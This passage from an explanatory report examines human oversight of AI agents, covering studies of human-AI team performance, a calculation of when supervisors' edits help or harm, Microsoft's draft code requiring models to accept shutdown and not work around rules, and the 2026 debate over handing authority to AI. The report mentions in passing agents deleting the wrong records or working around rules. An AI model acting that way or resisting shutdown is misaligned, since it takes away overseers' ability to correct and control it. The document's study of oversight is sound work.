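Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong. That would explain the results in both rows, though the experiments didn't test it directly. In over 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Those people had less to watch than someone supervising an agent through a long task, and they used AI that was years older than today's agents, so the averages describe earlier systems and may not apply to supervising agents now.

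Later work suggests that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten reported experiments in which participants were told, in at least some conditions, whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations scored 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with scores of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

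No study in the set randomized whether people received feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. But the pattern makes sense, because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not it is right, and people need to see outcomes to learn which ones to believe. Experience alone may therefore not make someone better at supervising agents whose mistakes take months to appear.

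Recent medical studies also find that people often add little to AI that is already better than they are. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and co-authors' review of 52 health-care studies, in which clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians averaged 28.97 on five cases when working alone and 33.62 with AI, while the AI alone averaged 33.80. The AI-only average comes from only five results, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the physicians' involvement.

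### Better agents and the right to stop them

Even if supervisors stay equally skilled, their edits can become harmful as agents improve. Suppose all mistakes are equally harmful, and a supervisor fixes half of the bad plans and spoils 5% of the good ones. If 20 of every 100 plans are bad, editing fixes 10 and spoils 4, for a net gain of 6. If a better agent makes 5 bad plans per 100, the same supervisor fixes 2.5 and spoils 4.75, for a net loss of 2.25. At these rates, editing does more harm than good when fewer than about 9% of plans are bad.

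This is a good argument for having people edit less, but it depends on the two kinds of mistake being equally harmful. If each remaining bad plan does ten times as much damage as a spoiled good one, the second supervisor's edits prevent a net 25 − 4.75 = 20.25 units of damage per 100 plans, where one unit is the damage from one spoiled good plan. Better agents also don't automatically have the information users have about their own needs. A supervisor who changes plans only to add that information might spoil very few good ones.

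The calculation also doesn't determine who may stop an agent. A person who plans worse than the agent can still notice that it is about to delete the wrong records, just as a driver can recognize an icy hill without knowing a better route. Anthropic's advice partly reflects this distinction. It made the automated check the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

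Microsoft has gone further by ranking human control above the task. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company released a 37-page draft in September to guide its models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

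The draft fits an earlier statement, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which favours AI that works within limits over highly autonomous systems. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was still asking for comments on the draft. The draft states what Microsoft wants, but it isn't evidence of how future models will behave when a person interrupts them.

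In November 2026, a public dispute broke out over how much authority people should eventually hand to AI. It began with *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), in which Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

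Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". She distinguishes between letting machines govern people and letting machines do more work independently. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei accused his rivals of sloganeering and that Suleyman agreed with him. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject.

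Studies of overrides can help a company decide how much work to let an agent do without approval, but not who should govern. That depends on whose authority people accept as legitimate as well as on who makes fewer mistakes. The studies also show that a right to intervene may have little effect in practice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a supervisor who is allowed to stop an agent at any time, but approves 19 of every 20 dangerous commands late in a session, has formal authority but little real authority.
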